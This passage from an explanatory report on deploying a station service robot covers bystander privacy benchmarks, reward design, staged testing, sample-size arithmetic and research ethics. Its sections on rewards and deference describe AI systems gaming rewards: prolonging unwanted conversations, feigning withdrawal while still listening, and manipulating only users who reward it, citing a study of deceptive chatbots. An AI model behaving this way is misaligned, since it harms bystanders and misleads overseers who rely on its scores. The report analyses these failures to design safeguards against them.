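| Qwen after fine-tuning | 93.3 | 92.7 | 82.0 | 93.8 | 90.2 |
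| Step-Audio-2-mini | 94.2 | 93.7 | 54.7 | 31.5 | 56.1 |
| Step-Audio after fine-tuning | 97.4 | 94.3 | 81.0 | 96.1 | 91.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the models without special training, but it failed to withhold the bystander's words on about four questions in ten. Llama-Omni2 scored 87% on protecting the bystander, but in selective mode it also got two thirds of the questions about the main speaker wrong. Its scores have an ordinary average of 58 and a harmonic mean of 34.

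Bystander Privacy Fine-Tuning trains a model further on 3,768 more mixtures made from the meeting recordings, with about 75,000 questions, half of them about the bystander. Each question comes with two instructions, one to answer generally and one to refuse if the question is about the bystander. The researchers trained small added components in the language part of two models and left everything else unchanged.

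After this training, Step-Audio-2-mini withheld the bystander's words on 96.1% of questions. The paper's abstract gives its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro as 47 percentage points, but the detailed results show a lead of 36.9 points over Gemini and 47 over the system that separates and transcribes voices first. On the volunteers' recordings, which are more like a station than the artificial mixtures are, it led Gemini by 24.6 points, still a large margin for a small model.

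The training also lowered Qwen's accuracy on the main speaker by almost three points in both modes. On the volunteers' recordings in selective mode, Qwen's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.8%, and Step-Audio's fell from 94.0% to 91.6%. In a station, a few more travellers might have to repeat a question as a result.

More worryingly, both models became much better at understanding bystanders in general mode, with Qwen rising from 48.2% to 82.0%. The training taught them to follow the voice in the background and then withhold its words when told to, so anyone who changed the instruction would have a better eavesdropper than before. Without the "I don't know" option, the trained Qwen still picked the correct answer about the bystander 55% of the time, against 25% by chance. In *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), GPT-4o similarly declined 89.5% of questions about recognising speakers but was right every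 time it answered. An operator should therefore use this training as a backup and still delete Ana's words before they reach the model.

SH-Bench has one main speaker per recording, and its designers warn that the trained models may fail when there are several, as when Ana and her brother ask the robot something together. The benchmark also measures disclosure, so it doesn't cover the ways a robot can bother people without disclosing anything.

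More recently, *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available speech models that can listen while they talk. MiniCPM-o 4.5 kept quiet, apart from brief acknowledgements, in 92.7% of the periods that called for silence, but PersonaPlex did so in only 4.1%. Even MiniCPM-o failed to stop talking in 44% of the scored cases where a person answered a question while it was speaking.

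*Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (2026) found that two of the older models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, start talking mainly when someone addresses them or pauses. The content of the speech made little difference, even when it described a hazard. If Ana stopped for breath near a robot running one of these models, it might start talking.

### Judges in the bystander's position

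In a preference comparison, a judge sees two versions of the same encounter and picks the better one. Software then learns a score *r* for each version so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If 80% of judges prefer a robot that leaves at once to one that first asks "Are you sure?", the first should score about 1.4 higher. Training makes the robot more likely to do whatever scores well.

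The result depends largely on who the judges are. Users can rate a robot's answers, but Ana has no answer to rate. The operator could pay volunteers to cross the hall twice with a suitcase while talking to a friend, and say which encounter with the robot they preferred. A cheaper method is to film the robot from a passer-by's position and have people compare the clips, though viewers may underestimate how unpleasant it is to have a machine close behind them. Judges should include kiosk staff who would hear the robot all day, wheelchair users, and people who dislike robots.

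Human labels are expensive and often inconsistent, so some researchers replace them with a rule. *SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of robot movements in a simulated crowd of six pedestrians. The rule ranks a movement without a collision above one with a collision. If both or neither collide, it ranks the one that gets closer to the robot's destination higher. Coming too close to people changes the strength of the preference by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which never reverses it. The team also tried the method on a real robot. The rule may be sensible for getting a delivery through a crowd, but a pedestrian would probably give less weight to the robot's progress.

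### Practice in simulated crowds

In reinforcement learning, software tries many actions and learns to repeat those that earn a high score. Simulation lets it make its worst mistakes without hitting anyone. The scoring in *SINRL* (2025) comes closest to judging the robot from a bystander's position. For each person near the robot, it deducts points for any difference between the robot's speed and theirs, and deducts more if the robot enters their personal space. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, lists other penalties, such as for intruding on a group or moving against the flow of pedestrians.

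Small choices in these formulas can matter a lot. *EmoBipedNav* (2025) penalises a robot only once per step, however many people's discomfort zones it enters, to avoid making it overly cautious. In any one step, the penalty for walking through a family of four is therefore no larger than the penalty for brushing past one commuter.

Simulated crowds are useful for teaching a robot to move around Ana without getting too close to her. The pedestrians in *SPLC* follow a formula for avoiding collisions, so they can't teach a robot to notice when she lowers her voice or when her brother is only being polite. The operator needs recordings of volunteers to teach those cues.

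### A reward for the station robot

Suppose the designers score each day of the robot's work as

R = H − 4U − 0.1L

H is the number of people who got help they wanted. U is the number of unwanted approaches, including replies to people who weren't talking to the robot. L is the total number of seconds lost to late exits, counted from when someone first shows that they want to leave. The 4 is the penalty for an unwanted approach in the earlier calculation about when to speak first. Ten seconds of lateness cancels the benefit of helping one person.

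Suppose a manager who wants more engagement adds a bonus for every second of conversation. The table compares four invented robots, assuming that a useful conversation takes 30 seconds. The clingy robot keeps each user 30 seconds too long. The pushy robot does this too, and it also speaks to everyone flagged by a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, holding each person for 30 seconds.

| Robot | H | U | L | Seconds of conversation | R | R with a bonus of 0.2 | R with a bonus of 0.3 |
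|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 85 | 2 | 20 | 2,570 | **75** | 589 | 846 |
| Clingy | 85 | 2 | 2,550 | 5,100 | −178 | **842** | 1,352 |
| Pushy | 95 | 245 | 10,200 | 13,050 | −1,905 | 705 | **2,010** |
| Mute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the conversation bonus, the reserved robot scores best. Each second the robot is late to withdraw lowers the reward by 0.1 but also counts as conversation, so with any bonus above 0.1 per second, holding on to users raises the total reward. At a bonus of 0.3, an unwanted approach earns a net positive reward if the person stays longer than 20 seconds. The robot would then score highest by picking people who are too polite, too slow or carrying too much to get away.

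A bonus of 0.3 looks large next to 1 point for helping someone, but a much smaller bonus can still encourage unwanted conversations. Many people hide their annoyance, so a robot won't notice every unwanted approach. If it records only a quarter of the unwanted approaches and late seconds, a bonus of 0.06 is enough for a 30-second unwanted conversation to raise the robot's total score.

*Learning on the Job* (Del Duchetto and Hanheide, 2022) describes a guide robot called Lindsey that learned from a reward of this type in a museum in Lincoln, England. Software estimated from the camera how engaged visitors were, and the robot received a positive reward after every action, even when engagement was low. Del Duchetto and Hanheide point out that this implicitly favoured longer tours. The robot had previously asked visitors whether they wanted to hear more about an exhibit, but now it made that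 decision itself. Visitors saw 22.8% more items per tour than before. Many probably enjoyed this, since they had chosen a tour and could walk away, but the reward couldn't distinguish visitors who were enjoying the tour from those who were being polite.

Research on chatbots also suggests risks in rewarding length. In simulated conversations, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) found that rewarding only the length of users' messages increased the users' distress and rumination. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations continued for over 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. This second finding is a correlation, but a length bonus could reinforce such claims if they do hold people's attention.

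Too heavy a penalty would instead train the robot to stay silent. If the penalty for an unwanted approach rises from 4 points to 50, the reserved robot loses 100 points for its two mistakes and its daily score drops to −17, below the mute robot's 0. One remedy is to subtract a point for each person who wanted help and didn't get it. The mute robot then scores −100 and the reserved one −32.

Nama and colleagues found that a model trained on random batches quickly learned never to speak, as silence was correct for about 28 of the 32 examples in a typical batch. Training it on equal numbers of examples where it should speak and where it should stay silent prevented this, but it then interrupted too often, because silence was correct for 87% of the test examples. This mismatch between training and use would be even greater in the station, where 98% of people want nothing from the robot.

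Raising the extra penalty for interruptions didn't solve the problem either. At penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the rates of wrong interruptions were 19.5%, 22.7% and 21.4%. Nama and colleagues suggest adjusting how confident the trained model must be before it speaks. That is easier than retraining, and an operator can do it separately for each site.

### Learning to look deferential

A robot may learn to sound deferential without deferring to people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly to earn heart reactions, which people often use to close a conversation warmly. The version with the largest weight on hearts received 28% more of them. But when the researchers pushed this reward too far, the model began repeating lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

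A station robot rewarded for polite exits could similarly start conversations just to end them politely. It could also say "I'll leave you in peace", step back half a metre and keep listening. Even the late-exit penalty can be gamed if it relies on the robot's own camera to detect when someone wants to leave. The robot might learn to keep asking questions so that people go on facing it, or to stand where they can't easily turn away. Human observers and a separate ceiling sensor would be harder to fool.

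A robot might also be considerate only towards people who would otherwise lower its score. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a chatbot that learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in simulated users who would reward it, and gave the others proper advice. If only complaints count against the station robot, it could learn to leave confident adults alone and keep bothering people who rarely complain. Designers should therefore also penalise unwanted approaches that nobody complained about.

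### People missing from the data

Suppose 50 of 10,000 training examples show a wheelchair user. A model that misreads all 50 can still be 99.5% accurate overall. In the station, it would misread 25 people a day. People who stammer, use sign language or avoid eye contact face the same risk.

The available data sets make this likely. The volunteers in SH-Bench were adults with professional-level English, and the group conversations in *When2Speak* were generated by a language model. Nama and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may not work equally well for different communication styles. The operator can pay people from the missing groups to record examples in the actual hall, give those groups a larger share of the training data than they have of passers-by, and report errors separately for each group.

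### Whose recordings to use

It would be perverse to train a robot to respect bystanders by using recordings of them without their consent. The hall offers the difficult examples that engineers want, including real echo, crowds and muttered asides. But a model can memorise parts of its training data, and deleting a recording afterwards doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

A further objection to letting a robot learn while it works is that it has to experiment on people. Lindsey's software gave extra weight to actions it had rarely tried, to find out how visitors would respond. That is a mild imposition on people taking a museum tour, but a station robot doing the same would approach Ana in a new way to find out whether she minds. The operator should stop the model from learning on duty and change it only by installing a new version that has been tested.

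Volunteers can supply much of the training data the robot needs by acting out private conversations with invented secrets. For SH-Bench, 100 people did this for about $6 each. The operator can't reuse those recordings because the licence covers only non-commercial research, but paying 100 people at the same rate would cost only about $600.

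## Testing before and during deployment

Once a supplier has trained the model and connected it to the robot's sensors and fixed rules, the operator must test how the whole robot behaves. The table lists the least intrusive tests first. Starting with the public would be quickest, but it would expose thousands of people to faults that the operator could have found with written questions or a few volunteers.

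| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | The model reads about a scene and chooses an action | Whether it recognises a private situation described in words | Whether the robot would notice that situation |
| Recorded audio | Engineers play conversations with known speakers to the software | What the software transcribes, withholds and answers | How people change what they say near a robot |
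| Simulation | A simulated robot moves through thousands of crowds | Collisions, blocked exits, the effects of a failed sensor or network | Whether people mind |
| Staged encounters | Volunteers meet the real robot in a closed area | How it responds to refusals at known moments | Surprises, and the reactions of people who would never volunteer |
| Supervised pilot | The robot works in the hall for limited hours with staff beside it | Unplanned situations and real demand | Rare harms, and the effect of meeting it every day for months |
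| Continuous monitoring | Observers and staff keep counting | The effects of updates, seasons and repetition | Harm that nobody notices or reports |

When a later stage turns up a fault, engineers should add that case to the earliest test that could have caught it.

### Written scenarios

Sullivan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Privacy Recognition for Social Robot Decision Making*, used contextual integrity to write 50 scenes in which a home robot picks up private information. They asked 450 people in the United States to read three scenes each and answer 15 questions about how sensitive the scene was and what the robot should do, such as whether to say it had collected data and when to delete it. This gave 27 sets of answers per scene. Ten language models then answered the same questions.

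When a question had only two options, six of the models always chose the one that protected privacy. People chose it about 87% of the time, so these models favored privacy somewhat more than people did. Questions with more options were harder, and the best model, Llama 4 Scout, matched 53% of people's answers to them.

The researchers also tried four ways of prompting the models with information about each participant: the person's general attitude to privacy, their sensitivity rating for the scene, both of these, and both plus their answers about another scene. Only the last method clearly helped, raising agreement on the questions with more options by about 12 percentage points on average. Grok 3, the best model overall, often did this by copying the example answers, which it repeated exactly in 42% of scenarios.

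That method needs a profile of each person, which a station robot shouldn't keep. A more serious limitation is that the models' answers only covered what a robot should do. Choosing "delete data immediately" doesn't show that a robot running the model would delete the data.

The October 2025 benchmark EAPrivacy shows how large the difference between choosing and doing can be. In *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models*, Shen, Li and Li (2025) tested 16 models on more than 400 scenarios in places such as homes, offices, hospitals and parks. The models received each scene as structured text, with cues such as "Audio: continuous speech", instead of real sound or images.

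| Task | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find a private object | A passport on a cluttered desk | Models found it in 26% to 96% of cases |
| Adapt to a changed situation | The robot comes to clean a room and finds a private meeting | The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the most suitable of three actions 59% of the time |
| Follow an order without exposing a secret | Clear a desk where somebody has hidden a gift | Models' plans disturbed or revealed the secret item in 71% to 98% of trials |
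| Put an emergency before privacy | A cry for help from a neighbour's flat | The main models chose the right one of two actions at least 95% of the time |

In the third task, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort always chose an acceptable action when given three options, two of which left the secret alone. When it had to write its own plan, it violated privacy in 78% of trials. A supplier could truthfully report only the first result, so the operator should test the model with the same controls and orders it will have in the hall.

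Shen and colleagues compared the models with only five human raters, who all had PhD-level education and knew American norms. When those raters disagreed about an action, the models' ratings were more uniform. An operator that scores its robot against an average opinion could miss a minority who strongly object. *InterSocialBench* (2026) has a more useful format for this because it records which action each person prefers and which of the others they would accept or reject, though its robots also work in homes.

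The operator could write pairs of station scenes that differ in one detail. In one version Ana asks her brother which platform they need, and in the other she asks the robot. Other pairs could change only a speaker's accent or add a wheelchair. The operator should run each scene many times, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. In some scenes, Ana's brother should tell the robot about her scan. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for this problem, in which someone reveals another person's information without that person's knowledge or consent.

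### Recorded speech

*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether speech models keep one speaker's secrets from another. Someone tells an assistant a secret, and later the same person or someone else asks about it. The benchmark contains 7,107 items and about 33 hours of audio in English and Chinese, nearly all of it in synthetic voices.

The test has three levels. At the easiest, the speaker says not to share the secret with anyone, so the model should refuse to reveal it to anyone who asks. At the next, the speaker says something like "Let's keep this between us", so the model should answer only that person. At the hardest, the speaker gives no instruction, and the model has to infer that a remark about, say, medical results is private. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in English.

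| Model | "Don't share this" | "Between us" | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text model, told who is speaking | 97.3 | 88.4 | 85.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.4 | 76.1 | 66.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 73.0 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.4 | 48.3 | 50.2 |
| Kimi-Audio after fine-tuning | 88.1 | 83.9 | 77.6 |

In the last two columns, a model that answered everybody or refused everybody would score about 50%, so the two open models without extra training did no better than chance. But both could follow a conversation between two people well enough to answer correctly about 90% of the time or more when Wang and colleagues asked about ordinary facts instead of secrets.

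These scores combine two errors: refusing to tell Ana her own secret and telling it to a stranger. The second is much worse for her. With no instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro withheld the secret in only 69% of the cases where it should have. An operator should ask a supplier for this figure separately.

The results held up reasonably well on real speech. Eighteen volunteers recorded 586 lines, and the open models again stayed near 50% at the two harder levels. Even the fine-tuned model's accuracy at the middle level fell by 6.4 points in English when the person asking sounded like the person with the secret.

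Wang and colleagues argue that completely separating users' histories would make a shared assistant less useful. That may be right for a family that shares a kitchen timer, but the station robot should still clear its history between users. The operator can use the test to check that it does. One volunteer tells the robot a secret and leaves, then another with a similar voice immediately steps up and asks for it.

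Everyone in VoxPrivacy speaks to the assistant, so a test of overheard speech also needs recordings like those in SH-Bench, where a bystander talks in the background. Engineers can play such recordings through loudspeakers in the empty hall at night, with the usual announcements running. This adds the building's echo without recording any travellers.

### From simulation to the hall

None of these three benchmarks tests robots in a public place. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a series of trials in Germany over three years. The researchers tested a book-recommending robot with a language model, a litter-collecting robot for parks, and a sweeping robot for a pedestrian underpass, first under controlled conditions and then in public.

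Their results support testing in stages. The sweeping robot cleaned up all ten coffee spills in a closed-off part of the underpass, but it spread the coffee around in the later public test. The book robot had trouble with background noise and an unstable network in a working library. Its score for a successful conversation rose from 35.7% in the laboratory to 43.2% in the library, but each figure comes from one conversation, so the rise isn't evidence of improvement.

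The trials provide much less evidence about bystanders. Members of the expert panel filled in the questionnaires at the public sites and never asked passers-by to complete them. In the underpass, many people kept away from the marked test area, so the marking changed how they behaved. The team had planned to measure whether people accepted the park robot's presence, but replaced this with a category for inclusivity and accessibility.

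Memmesheimer and colleagues did more for bystanders in their safety tests. Industrial standards largely assume healthy adult workers who know about the machine, so the team made test objects the size of a standing and a squatting five-year-old. They also drove the park robot into devices that measure the force of a collision. Under remote control, the robot moved faster than in autonomous mode and hit with more than the acceptable force. Operators should test every mode that staff can switch on, and shouldn't assume that a robot is safer because a person is driving it.

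Simulation can cover combinations of events that would be dangerous or tedious to stage, such as a train crowd arriving just as a laser scanner fails. Staged encounters can then test the real robot. In one, two volunteers talk about an invented illness beside it. In another, someone accepts the robot's help, then raises a palm halfway through its answer. Some volunteers should be given only an errand, such as finding platform four, because people who know the script may wait for the robot to act. Collision tests should use a padded dummy instead of children.

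The pilot should start with two quiet hours a day, with staff close enough to touch the robot, and run during rush hour only after the earlier sessions have gone well. It should also include whole days. Liang and colleagues report that at a university where one of their team deployed a robot, a motor overheated after several hours because more people than expected had kept the robot moving. On a rainy day people stayed in the building to keep dry instead of passing through.

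### Measures for bystanders

Public trials usually collect data on the people who use the robot. Heisler, Randecker and Becker-Asano (2026), in *A Case Study on the Acceptance of a Humanoid Robotic Head*, invited visitors at three public places to talk to a robot and fill in a questionnaire. On average, respondents found it fairly useful, and one in five thought it answered too slowly. These results would help a station operator improve its service, but the operator would need other measures to learn how the robot affects people who walk past.

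| Measure | How to calculate it | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted approaches | Approaches and replies to people who wanted neither, per 1,000 passers-by | Politeness hides annoyance |
| Time to withdraw | Seconds from the first sign of refusal until the robot is silent and making room | Observers may disagree about the first sign |
| Bystander words retained | Words still stored anywhere after a set time, per 1,000 spoken within range | A summary can preserve the meaning without the words |
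| Opt-outs honoured | Refusals obeyed, divided by all refusals made | The robot's log leaves out refusals it missed |
| Differences between groups | Each measure above, calculated separately for each group | Small groups give unreliable figures |

The first measure has to be the rate of unwanted approaches among everyone who passes the robot. With a weak detector, the station robot would speak to 245 people a day who don't want it to, a rate of 49 per 1,000. The reserved robot in the reward example made two such approaches, or 0.4 per 1,000. Observers can judge many cases by watching, and interviews near the exits will give some idea of how many they misjudge.

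For withdrawal, the operator should report the time within which the robot leaves 95% of people, and the longest case, because an average can be misleading. If the robot leaves 95 people after one second and five after 30 seconds, the average is only 2.45 seconds.

Planting invented sentences is a practical way to measure how much a robot retains of what bystanders say. A volunteer walks past the robot and tells a friend that "Aunt Halina keeps her violins in the bath". An hour later, an engineer searches the robot, its logs, its long-term memory and the supplier's records for Halina, violins and any summary about an eccentric aunt. Another volunteer asks the robot what it knows about Halina. Because the sentence is invented, nobody has to read a real conversation to run the check. The supplier has to give the engineer access to its records, or at least let an independent auditor search them.

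As in the reward, the operator also has to count people who wanted help and didn't get it. Otherwise, a robot that never spoke would score best. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) describes a café robot whose software includes a "reply gate" that lets it answer only greetings, remarks about the task and speech clearly meant for it. The operator needs to score a gate like this on both unwanted replies and missed requests for help.

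### How many clean encounters are enough

As with the survey of the hall, 300 encounters without a failure still allow a failure rate of about 1%, or 50 people a day. The rule behind that figure comes from a short calculation. If the robot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* encounters in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

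(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

To rule out more than one failure a day, the operator needs to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000 encounters. This takes 3 × 5,000, or 15,000, encounters without a failure. If each passer-by counts as an encounter, observers need to watch carefully for three full days of traffic, or 48 hours. If they see any failures, they need to watch for longer to reach the same conclusion.

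| Failures seen | Encounters needed to rule out more than one a day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | About 23,700 |
| 2 | About 31,500 |

These figures are optimistic. They hold only if the encounters are independent, but many of the same commuters return each day, and three ordinary weekdays include no football crowd. They also depend on observers noticing every failure. If observers notice only half, the operator needs twice as many encounters.

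An operator can also get a clean result by repeating the test enough times. A robot that fails in 0.5% of encounters has a 22% chance of getting through 300 without a failure. An operator who restarts the count after every bad run has about a 72% chance of at least one clean run in five attempts. Operators should set the number of encounters in advance and report all of them, including those before a repair.

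The count applies only to the software version the team tested. Memmesheimer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't systematically record software versions, which makes their trials hard to repeat exactly. A supplier of a hosted model may update it without the operator noticing, so the contract should fix the version and require notice of any change.

Comparing groups takes many people too. If the robot bothers 5% of travellers in general and 10% of wheelchair users, the operator would need to observe about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 25 wheelchair users a day, this would take more than 17 days, even if observers missed nobody and nobody came twice. Paid testers can make many more passes in an afternoon, but repeated passes by the same ten people only show how the robot treats those ten, so the operator should recruit as many different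 testers as it can.

Counting incidents is an impractical way to show that the worst harms are rare. Ruling out more than one serious injury a year would take about 5.5 million encounters without one, which is three years of traffic. The operator therefore has to rely on limits that engineers can check directly, such as low speed, low weight and a tested stop button.

### Experiments on people who didn't volunteer

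Counting people in the hall before the robot arrives requires little permission. According to the University of Manitoba's *Guidelines for Observational Research* (2024), researchers in Canada may observe people in public places without an ethics review if they don't stage an intervention or interact with anyone, the people observed have no reasonable expectation of privacy, and the published results identify nobody. The Panel on Research Ethics, which interprets the national policy, wants researchers to judge case by case whether a place counts as public.

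Bringing in a robot to see how people react is a staged intervention, so the exemption no longer applies. US rules lead to a similar result. The text published by the Social Security Administration exempts observation of public behaviour, even with sound recording, on conditions such as keeping the records in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone. A separate exemption covers harmless interventions, but Long Island University explains that it applies only to adults who agree beforehand. The university also says that observing children in public is exempt only if the researcher doesn't take part. A researcher whose robot starts talking to Zosia is probably doing more than observing.

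A review board can still waive consent. Diné College's *Waiver of Informed Consent* (2024) describes the American provisions, including the condition that the research "could not practicably be carried out" otherwise. The general waiver also requires that the risk be minimal, that the waiver not harm people's rights or welfare, and that researchers inform people afterwards where appropriate. A test of how strangers respond to an unexpected greeting might qualify, since asking them first would remove the surprise. Researchers shouldn't get a waiver to test whether the robot deletes overheard speech, because they can use volunteers who tell it invented secrets.

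Studies can receive ethics approval to film people who never agreed to it. For *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026), a hidden operator moved robotic benches 98 times in 26 hours to see whether passers-by would sit down. Somebody sat down in 33 cases, and nobody noticed in 14. With an ethics committee's approval, the researchers blurred identifiable features but didn't seek consent from people who were incidentally on camera, which seems proportionate for a moving bench. Blurring wouldn't protect people in a recorded conversation, because their words and voices would still be there.

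Hidden operators are harder to justify when they can hear bystanders. In Yu and colleagues' Sydney study of the robot stuck at a puddle, a second researcher listened to bystanders through a video call with a tablet inside the robot and chose the text it displayed. This made the robot more responsive than its software could have been, but someone speaking to it had no obvious way to know that a person was listening. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) found no standard practice for such studies and argued that researchers may have a duty to be open about what a robot can really do.

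Psychologists and economists disagree about deceiving research participants. According to *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (2016), psychologists permit it if the benefits justify it and participants eventually learn the truth. Economists object mainly because people who expect tricks behave differently in later experiments. This objection applies strongly to tests in a station, because travellers who learn that a person was secretly listening through the "robot" have good reason to doubt later signs saying that nobody is listening.

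*Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024) calls proper debriefing vital after deception. A researcher can explain everything before a participant leaves the laboratory, but most people in the station will have caught a train. Staff can speak to those who stop, and boards at the exits can explain the test and give a number for deletion requests, but many people will never see the boards. Debriefing is therefore a weak excuse for deceiving passers-by. The operator should use hidden listeners only with volunteers who have agreed that the team may withhold some details until the end. With the public, supervisors should be visible and the sign should say when a person can hear through the robot. Some people will then behave differently, which will make the results a little less natural.

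### Whether a company should meet the same standard

A company that pays for its own pilot may not need anyone's ethical approval. The American research rules, in Title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), mainly cover research that federal agencies conduct or support. Canada's policy, the Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 (2022)*, counts pilot studies as research whether or not the results are meant for publication. However, it excludes quality assurance, and a company might describe its pilot that way.

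Research ethics rules can also exclude bystanders through their definition of a participant. Guidance from the University of Waterloo (2024) doesn't count people as participants if they are not the focus of the research. A study of satisfied users could therefore ignore Ana, but researchers who measured whether the robot bothers her would have to treat her as a participant, which gives them a bad reason not to measure it. Memmesheimer and colleagues said their trials needed no ethical approval because they evaluated robots, not people, and collected no identifiable data. Their trials were low-risk, but a robot's conduct towards strangers is hard to evaluate without involving them.

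Companies can fairly reply that shops change their layouts, signs and sales pitches all the time without asking an ethics committee. A full review of every new greeting would be slow and protect almost nobody. But a robot, unlike a sign, can follow people and process their conversations, and Ana's exposure is the same whether a professor or a sales manager runs the test.

A commercial pilot should therefore meet the same standard of protection, through a quicker procedure. Before it starts, someone independent of the operator should review the plan together with a few regular travellers, a disabled passenger and a member of the station staff. These reviewers should be able to stop the pilot, as an American review board can suspend research it has approved. Small changes within agreed limits wouldn't need a new review, but a trial that gives half the passers-by a more insistent greeting would,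 even if the company calls it optimisation. The operator should publish the results, including the bad ones.

### Passing, pausing and withdrawing

Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that good performance in other areas must never offset a safety failure. The same rule should apply to bystanders, so the robot has to pass every line of this table separately. The numbers are starting values for the station, not established standards.

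| Measure | Pass | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted approaches | Confidently below 4 per 1,000 passers-by | Above 4 per 1,000 in a week's observations |
| Withdrawal | In 95% of refusals, silent within half a second and making room within three seconds | Any delay of more than ten seconds without a safety reason |
| Words retained | No planted sentence remains an hour later | Any bystander's words turn up where they shouldn't be |
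| Opt-outs | 300 clear staged refusals honoured in a row | The robot ignores a clear refusal |
| Groups | Every group meets the limits above | Any group falls outside them |
| Physical safety | No unintended contact, and forces safe for a child in every mode | Any collision, or a stop button that fails |

The limit of 4 per 1,000 comes from the earlier calculation, in which 90 welcome approaches a day could justify at most 22 unwanted ones. "Confidently below" means the upper end of the estimated range must be under the limit. In 15,000 observed passages, the limit corresponds to 60 unwanted approaches, but the robot passes only if observers see 47 or fewer. A robot that waits for people to speak first should make far fewer.

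After the robot passes the initial tests, an observer can count for a few hours each month at varying times, and volunteers can repeat the planted sentences and refusals. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026) concludes from 1,522 ratings by five models that a model's ratings of its own conversations are probably insufficient alone. Self-rating would be cheaper than these human checks, but the model can't rate how a passer-by felt if the robot never noticed her.

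Any staff member should be able to pause the robot without asking a manager. During a pause, it stands by the wall with its microphones off while people use the incident log to investigate the fault. Someone whose pay doesn't depend on the robot's use decides when it restarts. A new language model, a different microphone or a move to another part of the hall also requires a pause until the robot has repeated the tests whose results the change could affect.

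The operator should withdraw the robot altogether if:

- it seriously injures someone and engineers can't show that they have removed the cause
- the same fault leads to a second pause after a supposed repair
- the operator or a supplier has deliberately kept or sold bystanders' speech
- it can meet the limits only by becoming so reserved that it helps almost nobody
- clearer signs or one more person at the information desk would help travellers about as well

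The last condition needs a separate test. Before signing a long contract, the operator could put up better platform signs for two weeks and count how many people still look lost.
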